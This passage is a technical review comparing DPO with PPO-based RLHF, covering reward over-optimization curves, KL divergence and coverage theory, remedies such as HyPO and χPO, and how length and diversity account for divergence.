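Rafailov and colleagues fitted Gao and colleagues' PPO formula to DPO results, using GPT-4 win rates in place of gold rewards. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in $d$, the square root of KL, fitted about as well as the formula. Gao and colleagues had used a quadratic in $d$ for best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The DPO data thus support a hump-shaped curve in $d$, but they don't show that DPO follows the PPO formula in particular.

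Like Tang and colleagues' experiments, the 2024 study found no strong relationship between the implicit reward's accuracy and the win rate. The training loss didn't predict the win rate any better, so a developer who wants to stop at the peak win rate needs to have responses judged during training.

### How DPO over-optimizes without a reward model

The preference pairs leave much of DPO's implicit reward undetermined. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible responses and two contradictory labels, one preferring the first response to the second and the other the reverse. The loss is lowest when the policy treats these two responses equally. A policy that gives each of them half the time satisfies this, but so does one that always gives the third response, which isn't in the data.

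On a toy problem with one preference pair, training a small network with DPO, IPO or SLiC moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. Repeated DPO runs distributed that probability differently. This setup exaggerates the shortage of data, but real preference datasets also cover only a tiny share of possible responses.

The probability of the preferred responses often falls during DPO training. Rafailov and colleagues found that as it fell, the win rate of the summaries rose at first and declined only after a large drop in probability.

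### What the hump does to the claim of dominance

The 2023 paper's claim that DPO "strictly dominates" PPO on the sentiment task applies only to the KL values in its plot. A method can lead at low KL and fall behind later. Suppose two methods follow Gao and colleagues' formula, with these made-up constants:

| Method | $\alpha$ | $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ | Gain at 4 nats | Gain at 7.4 nats | Gain at 28 nats |
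|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.31 | 1.36 (peak) | 0.88 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.18 | 1.36 | 1.59 (peak) |

If the curves for A and B cross beyond 7 nats, a plot that ends there would show A dominating B, even though B can produce the better policy. There is no evidence that PPO and DPO cross on the sentiment task, where PPO's KL targets went up to 12 nats. But because curves can cross, we can't assume that a lead in one KL range holds in another without measuring it.

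Over-optimization also makes final checkpoints misleading. A checkpoint past the peak isn't on the method's frontier, because an earlier one had a higher reward at a lower KL. A frontier built from frequent checkpoints leaves out the decline, but a table of final checkpoints may list a policy that was better a quarter of the way through training. This could have lowered the larger DPO policy's score in the *REBEL* comparison, and it could do the same to a PPO run that went on too long.

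Rafailov and colleagues trained no PPO policies, so their 2024 study can't show which method has the higher peak. Their curves resemble those of Gao and colleagues, but the heights of the peaks aren't comparable because the two studies used different prompts, models and measures of quality. Peak heights were comparable in Tang and colleagues' test of online and offline IPO.

Ackermann and colleagues also used one gold reward model to judge DPO and GRPO with a fixed KL penalty. GRPO's win rate was 16 points higher than DPO's with Pythia-1B, 6 and 11 points higher with two Qwen models, and only half a point higher with Pythia-2.8B. These win rates come without KL values, so they don't show which method was better at equal KL.

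### How much divergence can the data support?

If quality peaks, a developer needs to know how far to let the policy move. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, a paper from September 2026, relate the answer to the number of preference comparisons, $M$. They prove that the gain in gold reward is at most

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

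where $K$ is the KL budget in nats, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gold reward across responses, and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. They also construct a dataset and a policy that come within a constant factor of this bound. The best KL budget therefore grows in proportion to $\log M$. A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one brings little further gain.

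This is like picking the best of many random draws. The highest of $m$ draws from a normal distribution is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log m}$ above the average. $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses, so they can't be used to find anything better than the best of those. A KL budget of $K$ nats is enough to pick the best of about $e^K$ responses. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, which doubles the useful KL budget but raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

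The proof relies on strong assumptions:

- The gold rewards of different responses are independent draws from one normal distribution, so learning about one response reveals nothing about a similar one. Real reward models do generalize between similar responses.
- The reference policy chooses responses without regard to their reward.
- The comparison pairs don't depend on the rewards or on later prompts. This excludes collecting new labels on the policy's own samples as it improves.

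The bound also levels off at high KL instead of falling, so it explains why extra divergence stops helping but not why it does harm. The harm comes from the errors of a particular proxy.

Aouad and colleagues tested the relationship with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-$n$ sampling could reach. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and did slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the labels were noisy. These results are strong evidence for slow, logarithmic growth, but weaker evidence for the square root.

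These experiments involved no policy training or human labeling. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted up to 8,192 samples per prompt from a fixed model, and best-of-$n$ sampling at that scale reaches a KL divergence of only about 8 nats. PPO and DPO policies often move much further, partly because training changes many things that don't affect the reward. For the 92,000 TL;DR pairs, $\log M$ is about 11 nats, but this isn't a stopping point for DPO, since the theory gives the budget's growth rate and not its exact value for a trained network.

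DPO's loss does not require its KL to follow this rule. In the sentiment reruns from *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, going from 7,500 to 10,000 pairs raised KL about tenfold but raised $\log M$ by only 3%.

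## Why can DPO end up further from the reference than its beta implies?

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' log-ratios in each dataset pair, and $\beta$ sets how wide that gap should become. If probability moves to responses outside the dataset, the loss can stay the same while the realized KL rises by many nats. PPO estimates its KL penalty from the policy's own samples, so the same shift lowers its objective.

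### An example with three responses

Suppose the reference gives almost half of its probability to each of two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$. It gives a third response, $y_3$, a probability of $e^{-20}$, or about one in 500 million. The dataset compares only $y_1$ and $y_2$, and labelers prefer $y_1$ 75% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the DPO loss is lowest when $y_1$ is three times as likely as $y_2$. Many policies meet that condition:

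| Probabilities of $y_1$, $y_2$, $y_3$ | DPO loss | KL(policy ‖ reference), nats | KL(reference ‖ policy), nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75, 0.25, almost 0 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.56 | 3.60 | 0.37 |
| 0.30, 0.10, 0.60 | 0.56 | 11.38 | 1.06 |

The third column is the reverse KL, the realized KL that belongs on a frontier plot. The last column is the forward KL, which swaps the two distributions and averages over the reference's responses. Moving 20% of the probability to $y_3$ adds about 3.5 nats to the reverse KL but only 0.22 to the forward KL, because the reference almost never produces $y_3$.

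The first policy is the optimum of the PPO objective unless $y_3$ has an extremely high reward. The second would be optimal only if the reward of $y_3$ were 19.3 higher than that of $y_2$, whereas the reward of $y_1$ is only 1.1 higher. The dataset has no comparison that could support or refute such a reward.

In the last row, even the preferred response is less likely than it was under the reference. *C2-DPO* (2025) explains that the loss imposes only one condition on two probabilities, so a whole line of policies minimizes it. Some of these policies raise both probabilities, and others lower both. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the fall in the preferred response's probability "likelihood displacement" and describes how training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can sharply raise the probability of "Yes".

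Since the loss is the same for all three policies, which one training reaches depends on the starting point, the network and the optimizer. A language model uses the same parameters for every response, so an update that makes $y_2$ less likely can also make $y_3$ more likely.

If $y_3$ rises to a probability of 1% under PPO, a batch of 512 responses will contain about five copies of it, each with a log-ratio of 15.4 nats. At $\beta = 1$, PPO subtracts 15.4 from the reward of each copy, which pushes its probability back down. When $y_3$ is too rare to appear in a batch, it contributes very little to the true KL. The penalty is proportional to $\beta$, so at $\beta = 0.05$ it is only 0.77, and a reward model that overrates $y_3$ by more than that can still drive its probability up.

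A policy with a lower DPO loss can have both a lower win rate and a larger KL from the reference. In another example with three responses, *Preference learning made easy* (2025) compares two policies with losses of 0.59 and 0.64. The policy with the lower loss has a win rate of 69%, against 70% for the other, and its KL is larger.

### What the data has to cover

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turned this problem into a general result about coverage. They assume the preference pairs come from the reference and measure coverage by the ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Global coverage means this ratio stays below some constant for every policy and every response. Local coverage requires such a bound only for policies within a certain KL of the reference.

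In the example, the ratio for $y_3$ can reach $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. Global coverage therefore holds formally, but the constant is too large to be useful.

Song and colleagues' main negative result concerns a reference that gives $y_3$ no probability at all. They assume that DPO has learned almost perfectly, so that its implicit reward has a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$ over the reference's responses. Some policies that meet this condition still have an infinite KL, which the following construction shows:

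1. Start from the optimal policy, which divides all its probability between $y_1$ and $y_2$.
2. Lower the implicit rewards of both responses by $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The gap between them stays the same, so the predicted preferences don't change.
3. Both probabilities shrink by a factor of $e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\beta}$, and the freed probability goes to $y_3$.

With $\sqrt{\varepsilon} = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a tiny error in the implicit rewards leaves 18% of the probability unconstrained, and this share grows as $\beta$ shrinks.

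Xu and colleagues had already constructed a case where DPO chose a response that RLHF would never give. Song and colleagues say that construction required arbitrarily large errors in the learned reward, and that earlier ones also assumed labelers who always agree. Their own result holds with noisy Bradley–Terry labels and a nearly perfect fit. They also prove a version for IPO that holds even when training reaches the exact minimum of its loss.

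The result shows only that such policies exist. A real language model gives every string some probability, so its KL is finite, and ordinary training may never approach the worst case. But fitting responses from the reference well doesn't guarantee a small KL.

### A limit for RLHF

For RLHF, Song and colleagues prove that the optimal policy satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

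if the learned reward always lies between $-R'$ and $R'$. The reference pays no KL penalty, so the optimal policy's reward minus its penalty must be at least the reference's reward. The policy's reward is at most $R'$ and the reference's is at least $-R'$, which leaves room for a penalty of at most $2R'$. Dividing by $\beta$ gives the limit.

This argument applies even when optimization is imperfect, as long as the PPO policy's penalized reward is no lower than the reference's. In the three-response example, suppose $y_1$ and $y_2$ have rewards of 0.55 and −0.55, and all the reward model's outputs stay within that range. The limit is then 1.1 nats, which rules out both policies that use $y_3$.

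In practice the limit can be very loose. With $\beta = 0.05$ and rewards between −5 and 5, it is 200 nats. The PPO runs with this $\beta$ reached roughly 50 and 85 nats, which is consistent with the limit.

The comparison also assumes that PPO's reward model gives bounded scores, but it places no such bound on DPO's implicit reward, which is a log-ratio with no natural limit. If the reward model could give $y_3$ an unlimited score, RLHF would fail in the same way, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. They justify the assumption by noting that developers routinely clip or normalize reward-model scores.

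From these results, Song and colleagues derive guarantees for both methods. RLHF's shortfall from the optimum is at most proportional to the local coverage constant, and DPO's to the global one. The local constant is never larger than the global one, so RLHF has the better guarantee, but the local constant can still be enormous. Under a KL limit of 1.1 nats, a policy can give $y_3$ a probability of almost 7%, more than 30 million times what the reference gives it. So limiting the KL does not fully solve the coverage problem, even for PPO.

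### Adding a measured penalty to DPO

Song and colleagues address this problem with Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which adds a KL penalty measured on fresh samples to the DPO loss. At each step, HyPO computes the DPO loss on a batch of stored pairs and samples new responses from the current policy. It estimates the reverse KL from the log-ratios of the new responses and adds this estimate to the loss with a weight of $\lambda$. The new responses need no preference labels, so HyPO doesn't use a reward model or a value model.

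Song and colleagues tested HyPO on TL;DR summaries, with a setup much like the *REBEL* experiment's. Both methods trained for one epoch with $\beta = 0.05$, and HyPO used $\lambda = 0.0001$.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | Reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.17% | 0.16 | 44.90 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.44% | 0.37 | 27.07 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.39% | 2.43 | 68.95 |
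| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.50% | 2.51 | 48.98 |

HyPO lowered the KL by 18 to 20 nats, and its win rates were 4 to 6 points higher. The KL differences are far larger than the variation between seeds. The gain in win rate is clearer for the larger model, whose rewards were about the same under both methods.

Because $\lambda$ is so small, an 18-nat reduction in KL lowers the penalty term by only about 0.002, whereas the DPO loss starts training at 0.69. If HyPO minimized its combined loss, its DPO loss on the preference pairs was at most about 0.002 higher than DPO's. The DPO policy would then have moved 18 nats further from the reference for almost no improvement in its own loss, much as in the three-response example.

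Like *REBEL*, this experiment compares one setting per method instead of full frontiers. In a separate test with five epochs of training, HyPO limited KL growth better than DPO did.

HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO. The smaller HyPO model had about the same KL as PPO in *REBEL*, but its win rate was about 5 points lower. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalize better, an advantage HyPO lacks. So excess KL seems to explain only part of DPO's disadvantage on summaries.

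The fresh samples also make training slower. On the summarization task, DPO took one to two hours and HyPO took four to five. With an 8-billion-parameter chat model, DPO took 3 hours and HyPO took 18. HyPO's chat model had a higher length-controlled win rate, 30.7% against 28.4%, but HyPO also included a length penalty, so the KL term may not explain the whole improvement.

Chen and colleagues applied the same idea to a different algorithm, which learns from stored pairs by testing small random changes to the model. Their online version uses unlabeled samples to control the reverse KL. Like Song and colleagues, they have to assume coverage separately, since the KL limit doesn't provide it.

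### Remedies that use only stored responses

An option that takes less compute is to add an ordinary fine-tuning term to the DPO loss, which rewards the policy for giving high probability to the reference's responses. This in effect penalizes the forward KL. It works in the three-response example because the DPO loss is the same for all three policies, so even a weak penalty favors the first.

But the penalty stays weak however improbable $y_3$ is under the reference. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) points out that the reverse KL becomes infinite if a policy uses a response that the reference never gives, while the forward KL adds only a finite penalty. If the policy puts 20% of its probability on such a response, that penalty is the 0.22 nats in the table, which a larger improvement in fit can outweigh.

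*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) attributes the problem to the way DPO estimates its regularizer. When the data covers only some of the possible pairs, the regularizer depends on the relative gap within each pair and leaves the absolute probabilities undetermined. The paper proposes keeping the full regularizer in the loss.

Another approach adjusts $\beta$ during training. In ε-DPO, Lee and colleagues estimate how the policy would behave on each pair with a slightly higher or lower $\beta$ by mixing the outputs of the current policy and the reference. ε-DPO lowers $\beta$ for that pair if a lower value would separate the two responses more clearly, and raises it if a higher value would. In tests of a 2-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dialogues, its best win rate was higher than DPO's. But ε-DPO doesn't sample from the policy during training,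 so it can't directly measure probability that has moved to responses like $y_3$.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that the KL penalty itself is too weak. The paper's method, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing $\log z$ with $z + \log z$, where $z = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This adds a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the ratio rather than its logarithm, so it discourages responses that the reference rarely gives much more strongly.

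With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.05$, the best policy under a KL penalty can make a response up to $e^{20}$ times as likely as the reference does. Under the χPO penalty, the limit is within a constant factor of 21 times.

In an example adapted from Huang, Zhan and colleagues, the reference gives a safe response half of the time, each of two rare responses once in 2,000 tries, and a useless response the rest of the time. The safe response has a reward of 0.5, one rare response has a reward of 1, and the others have a reward of 0. A dataset of 1,000 pairs has about a 14% chance of containing neither rare response. Such a dataset contains no information about which rare response is the good one, so the learned reward may favor the wrong one.

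If that happens and $\beta = 0.05$, DPO gives the wrong response about 96% of the time, and its true reward falls to about 0.02. With the same learned reward and $\beta$, χPO gives the wrong response only about 0.5% of the time and almost always gives the safe one. A larger $\beta$ would keep DPO closer to the reference, but Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that in examples like this no value of $\beta$ works well. Adding a fine-tuning term to DPO doesn't solve the problem either.

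PPO can fail in the same way. The DPO policy in the example is the exact optimum for its learned reward under a KL penalty, so a perfectly optimized PPO run with the same reward model and penalty would reach the same policy. Fresh samples would make PPO's KL measurement accurate, but they wouldn't correct the reward model.

χPO's theoretical guarantee is stronger than DPO's. The number of pairs it needs depends on how well the data covers the particular policy that one hopes to match, whereas for DPO it depends on coverage of every possible policy. But the guarantee assumes that implicit rewards stay within a limited range for all responses, including those outside the dataset. For a reasonable limit, this assumption already excludes the policy that gives $y_3$ 20% of the time. Huang, Zhan and colleagues note that one could in principle remove such policies before training, though this may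 be hard to do in practice.

### When the network can't represent the optimum

Ji and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF approach the optimal policy $\pi^*$ in different ways even with unlimited samples from the reference, so missing data is not the only reason the two can end up at different policies. Their theorem covers the version of DPO that trains on reward-model scores. As the number of scored responses per prompt grows without limit, this version minimizes the forward KL to the optimum, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi)$, while RLHF minimizes the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Both divergences measure distance from the optimal policy, not from the reference.

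The difference matters only when the network can't represent $\pi^*$ exactly and has to settle for an approximation.

Suppose the optimal policy gives each of two good responses 49.5% of the time and a poor response 1% of the time. Suppose also that a limited network can represent only the two policies below.

| Probabilities (good, poor, good) | Reverse KL to the optimum | Forward KL to the optimum |
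|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | 0.70 | 1.61 |
| 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 | 1.18 | 0.46 |

RLHF would select the first policy, which concentrates on one good response. Score-based DPO would select the second, which covers both good responses but gives the poor one 40% of the time. If the reference rarely gives the poor response, the second policy will also have a large KL from it.

Ji and colleagues give a reason to expect this limitation in practice. Language models write one token at a time, and earlier theoretical work proved that such models can't represent every distribution of the form $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$. That proof doesn't establish how large the error is for a modern model on an ordinary task.

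They also looked for the effect in policies trained on the sentiment task. For one test prompt, they drew 256 completions from the SFT model, estimated the ratio of each policy's probability to the SFT model's, and compared these ratios with the optimal policy's. EXO, which minimizes the reverse KL, matched the optimum closely on completions that the SFT model found likely. DPO gave too much probability to the unlikely ones, as the theorem would predict.

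The plot is suggestive, but it has no PPO curve, and the DPO policy was trained on ordinary preference pairs, for which the theorem doesn't strictly hold. All the completions came from the SFT model, so even the "unlikely" ones were common enough to appear among 256 samples. A response with a probability of $e^{-20}$ would almost certainly not appear. The experiment therefore concerns a milder form of drift than the three-response example.

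### When DPO does as well or better

DPO also has a guarantee when the data has good global coverage. Song and colleagues prove that its shortfall from the optimum is then at most proportional to the coverage constant times the square root of the error in its implicit reward. This guarantee can be useful even if the dataset doesn't contain every possible response, because a network can generalize from the responses it was trained on.

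Song and colleagues illustrated this with 100 artificial responses, each described by 16 features. The preference pairs covered only the first 50, and the best response was among the other 50. Both DPO and an online method lowered the average log-probability of the preferred responses and raised the log-probability of the best response. So a fall in the probability of preferred responses can be a good sign if the probability moves to a better response.

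The result was different in a test with 500 responses that shared no features. DPO raised the average probability of responses outside the dataset, although the data contained no information about whether they were good. Raising their probability helps only if the network generalizes correctly from the dataset.

Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, identify conditions that favor each method. They assume unlimited data and perfect optimization, and judge a policy by its gold reward minus $\beta$ times its KL from the reference. The result depends on whether the reward model can represent the gold reward and whether the policy network can represent the optimal policy:

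| Reward model | Policy network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Adequate | Tie |
| Adequate | Inadequate | RLHF is at least as good and sometimes better |
| Inadequate | Adequate | DPO is at least as good and sometimes better |
| Inadequate | Inadequate | Tie if both can express the same rewards, otherwise either can win |

The second row is consistent with Ji and colleagues' theorem. Fresh samples don't necessarily help in that case, since Shi and colleagues found an example in which online DPO still did worse than RLHF. In the third row, DPO does better because it never uses the inadequate reward model.

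Shi and colleagues think the second row is more common than the third, which fits Swamy and colleagues' view that judging a response is easier than writing one. A policy's target is more complicated than a reward model's because the policy must choose each token according to the rewards of all the ways the response might continue.

The same difference can affect how much data each method needs. Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task in which the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. From $n$ preference pairs, a reward model can achieve an error of about $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$, while DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$. This favors RLHF when data is scarce, but DPO's bound shrinks faster as $n$ grows. With 1,000 features of which 5 matter, and ignoring constants, the two bounds meet at about 29,000 pairs, beyond which the result no longer shows that RLHF is better.

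They also tested the main predictions with GPT-2-large and a gold reward for harmlessness. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. As predicted, RLHF did better with the weak policy and DPO with the weak reward model. These tests used online DPO, though, so they provide little evidence about how far an offline DPO policy drifts.

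Shi and colleagues cite the 2023 sentiment frontier as an example of the third row, arguing that PPO's reward model was fairly weak after only three epochs of training. A weak reward model could explain why DPO beat the version of PPO that used it, but not why DPO also beat PPO-GT, which didn't use a learned reward.

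## What is the divergence spent on, and can a frontier plot rank two methods?

KL divergence counts every change in what a policy writes, whether or not the change raises reward. A policy can move many nats from the reference by repeating the same few responses, without gaining any reward. A frontier plot can still rank two methods by the reward they reach at equal KL, provided that distance from the reference matters in its own right and that experimenters built both curves the same way. It can't show which method optimized harder or why one moved further.

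### Divergence that earns no reward

For a single prompt, the KL divergence splits exactly into two parts. If $s$ is the reward of a response, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(s) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(s)\big)}_{\text{rewarded KL}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid s)\big)\Big]}_{\text{unrewarded KL}}.$$

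Rewarded KL measures how much the mix of rewards has changed. Unrewarded KL comes from changes among responses that have the same reward. Unrewarded KL is zero on the ideal frontier, because $\pi^*$ multiplies the probabilities of responses with equal reward by the same factor. In the 0/1 example, the policy that always gives one particular successful response has a KL of 4.6 nats, of which 0.69 are rewarded and 3.9 are unrewarded.

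Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out the case of 0/1 rewards in full. Infinitely many policies succeed every time, and the one closest to the reference is the reference restricted to its successful responses. If the reference succeeds with probability $A$, that policy's KL is $-\log A$. Reaching a lower success rate $\mu$ takes at least

$$\mu \log \frac{\mu}{A} + (1-\mu) \log \frac{1-\mu}{1-A}$$

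nats, and this expression equals the rewarded KL of any policy with that success rate. An experimenter who knows both success rates for a prompt can therefore subtract this amount from the measured KL to find how much was unrewarded. With graded scores, few responses tie exactly, so the experimenter would first have to group the scores into ranges.

### How much KL does a positive film review need?

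PPO's KL targets in the 2023 sentiment experiment were 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats, whereas full reward in the 0/1 example requires 0.69 nats. The table extends that comparison with a rough calculation that doesn't come from the DPO paper. The middle column assumes that each review is either positive or negative. The right-hand column assumes that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the reference policy.

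| KL (nats) | Reference's success rate at which full reward takes this much KL | Best average score at this KL, with evenly spread scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 50% | 0.82 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.98 |
| 6 | 0.25% | 0.999 |
| 9 | 0.012% | 0.99995 |
| 12 | 0.0006% | 0.999998 |

A model fine-tuned on ordinary film reviews probably writes positive ones much more often than 5% of the time, so 3 nats should be more than enough for full reward on a 0/1 scale. With graded scores, the policy can always gain more reward, but going from 3 to 12 nats adds less than 0.02. The reruns of this experiment with the offset version of DPO fit the calculation, since one policy reached a reward of about 0.8 at 0.4 nats.

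If the score has no upper limit, reward can keep rising as KL grows. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that a policy's reward gain over the reference is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ if the reference's rewards have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. When the rewards are exactly normal, the optimal policy reaches this bound, and its gain doubles from 2.4 standard deviations at 3 nats to 4.9 at 12. A classifier's log-odds have no upper limit, so a large KL could be worthwhile when reward is measured in log-odds.

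Differences between prompts raise the KL needed for full reward. Suppose the reference succeeds 90% of the time on half the prompts and 10% of the time on the rest. Its average success rate is 50%, but full reward takes 1.2 nats on average, instead of the 0.69 needed if every prompt had a 50% success rate. An opening like "The worst film I have" makes a positive review rare, and a few such prompts can add a lot to the average KL. A single $\beta$ also affects prompts unevenly: by Dymetman's formulas, the $\beta$ that raises a 50% success rate to 90% raises a 10% rate only to 50%.

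Even with these corrections, much of a 12-nat divergence on the sentiment task probably contributed very little to the plotted reward. PPO's adaptive controller doesn't prevent this, because it keeps lowering $\beta$ until the KL reaches the target, even if the reward has almost stopped rising.

### Length

In their 2024 study, Rafailov and colleagues looked at how closely DPO's divergence tracks the length of responses. They sampled responses to held-out prompts from each policy and fitted the regression

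$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \gamma\, |y| + \epsilon,$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the response and the left-hand side is the log-ratio whose average estimates the KL. Length explained much more of the variation for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger ones. At every model size, it also explained more when the KL budget was small. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a policy with limited capacity, whether from a small network or a tight KL budget, relies more on simple features such as length.

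The regression describes how log-ratios vary from one response to the next, not what share of the KL went into making responses longer. A response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so a policy that gave every token it wrote 1.5 times the reference's probability would show a perfect correlation between log-ratio and length, even if its responses were no longer than before.

Changing only the length of responses takes little KL. The split used above for rewards also works for lengths. If lengths are roughly normal and their spread stays the same, making responses one standard deviation longer takes 0.5 nats, and making them two standard deviations longer takes 2 nats. The 2.8-billion-parameter DPO policy in *REBEL* had a KL of 64 nats, so nearly all of its divergence must have come from word choice, not directly from length. But longer responses contain more tokens at which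 the two models can differ.

Rafailov and colleagues also trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model with a length correction in the DPO objective. At low KL, the corrected policies had lower win rates than ordinary DPO, but higher win rates once the comparison adjusted for length. The order of two curves of win rate against KL can therefore depend on whether the judge adjusts for length. Over-optimization remained and may have worsened, so length was not the only feature that DPO exploited.

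### Diversity

Two policies with the same KL can differ greatly in how varied their responses are. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, write the KL penalty as a difference,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - H(\pi).$$

The cross-entropy $H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ is large when the policy's responses are unlikely under the reference, and the entropy $H(\pi)$ is large when the policy's responses are varied. Suppose one policy always gives a response that the reference gives 1% of the time. Another policy chooses evenly among 100 responses, each of which the reference gives 0.01% of the time. Both have a KL of 4.6 nats. If all these responses have the same reward, the two policies are at the same point on a frontier plot, even though only the second gives varied responses.

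Some loss of diversity is part of the optimum that DPO and PPO share. Slocum and colleagues show that when a share $p$ of people prefer one of two responses, the optimal policy gives that response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, p^{1/\beta}$. If 80% prefer it, $\beta = 0.1$, and the reference policy is evenly split, the optimal policy gives the preferred response 99.9999% of the time.

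Even weak preferences can use up KL in this way. Suppose 60% of people prefer one of two synonyms that the reference uses equally often. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy uses the preferred synonym 98% of the time, which takes 0.6 nats. Ten independent choices like this in one summary take 6 nats. They increase the reward somewhat, but a reader might not notice the improvement.

Slocum and colleagues gave the entropy and the cross-entropy their own coefficients to control diversity separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on Anthropic's dialogues and got more varied responses with less loss of quality than by raising the sampling temperature of a DPO model. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) tests different divergences within DPO and reports that reverse KL usually gave the best alignment performance but less diverse responses than some alternatives. The paper also found that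 its family of DPO methods used divergence more efficiently than PPO, although later summarization experiments mostly favored PPO.

Measurements on full training pipelines show how much the data matters. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tests versions of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on 15 tasks. It samples 16 responses per prompt and measures how much the responses differ in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

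| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | RL | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (trained on reasoning traces) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (trained on broader data) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (RL applied directly to the base model) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

DPO removed far more diversity from the Instruct version than from the Think version, which had already lost most of its diversity. In both versions, the RL stage followed DPO and used automatically checkable rewards with no KL penalty, so the table doesn't compare DPO with PPO. Much of the lost diversity wouldn't appear on a reward–KL plot, because the plot measures distance from the fine-tuned model and the largest losses occurred before that model existed.

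Karouzos and colleagues also separated the removal of wrong answers from narrowing among correct ones, which resembles the split between rewarded and unrewarded KL. When they counted only correct answers, 38% of the drop in diversity remained on MBPP, a set of programming problems, and 83% remained on IFEval, which tests whether responses follow formatting instructions. A loss of diversity can thus be mostly useful correction on one task and mostly unrewarded narrowing on another.

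### Does training on fresh samples find nearby solutions?

If many policies earn the same reward, a method that tends to find the one closest to the starting model will have less unrewarded KL. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that RL has this tendency compared with supervised fine-tuning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with dozens of hyperparameter settings for each method. The RL runs used GRPO with a 0/1 reward and no KL penalty. At similar accuracy on the new task, the RL policies had moved less from the starting model and kept more of their earlier abilities.

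A further test on the science questions comes closer to DPO because it includes SimPO, an offline loss on pairs of correct and incorrect answers. It compared SimPO and supervised fine-tuning with two RL methods, GRPO and a simpler one that learns only from correct answers. The RL methods reached the same accuracy as the others with a much smaller KL. Learning from incorrect answers made little difference, so the smaller KL seems to come from training on the policy's own samples.

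SimPO resembles DPO in widening the gap between two responses, but its loss has no reference model, and its incorrect answers came from another model. DPO trained on pairs from its own reference might stay closer to that reference, so the SimPO result is only indirect evidence about DPO and PPO. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise attributes RL's lower forgetting to on-policy data rather than KL regularization. In that paper, sampling responses once from the initial policy was not enough to limit forgetting, but sampling new ones at every epoch could be. Similarly, semi-online DPO did about as well as fully online DPO.

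Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, RL with a 0/1 reward converges to the closest policy that always succeeds. Each update reweights responses that the policy already gives, which keeps it near its starting point. The proof assumes that any mixture of two available policies is also available, which generally isn't true of neural networks.

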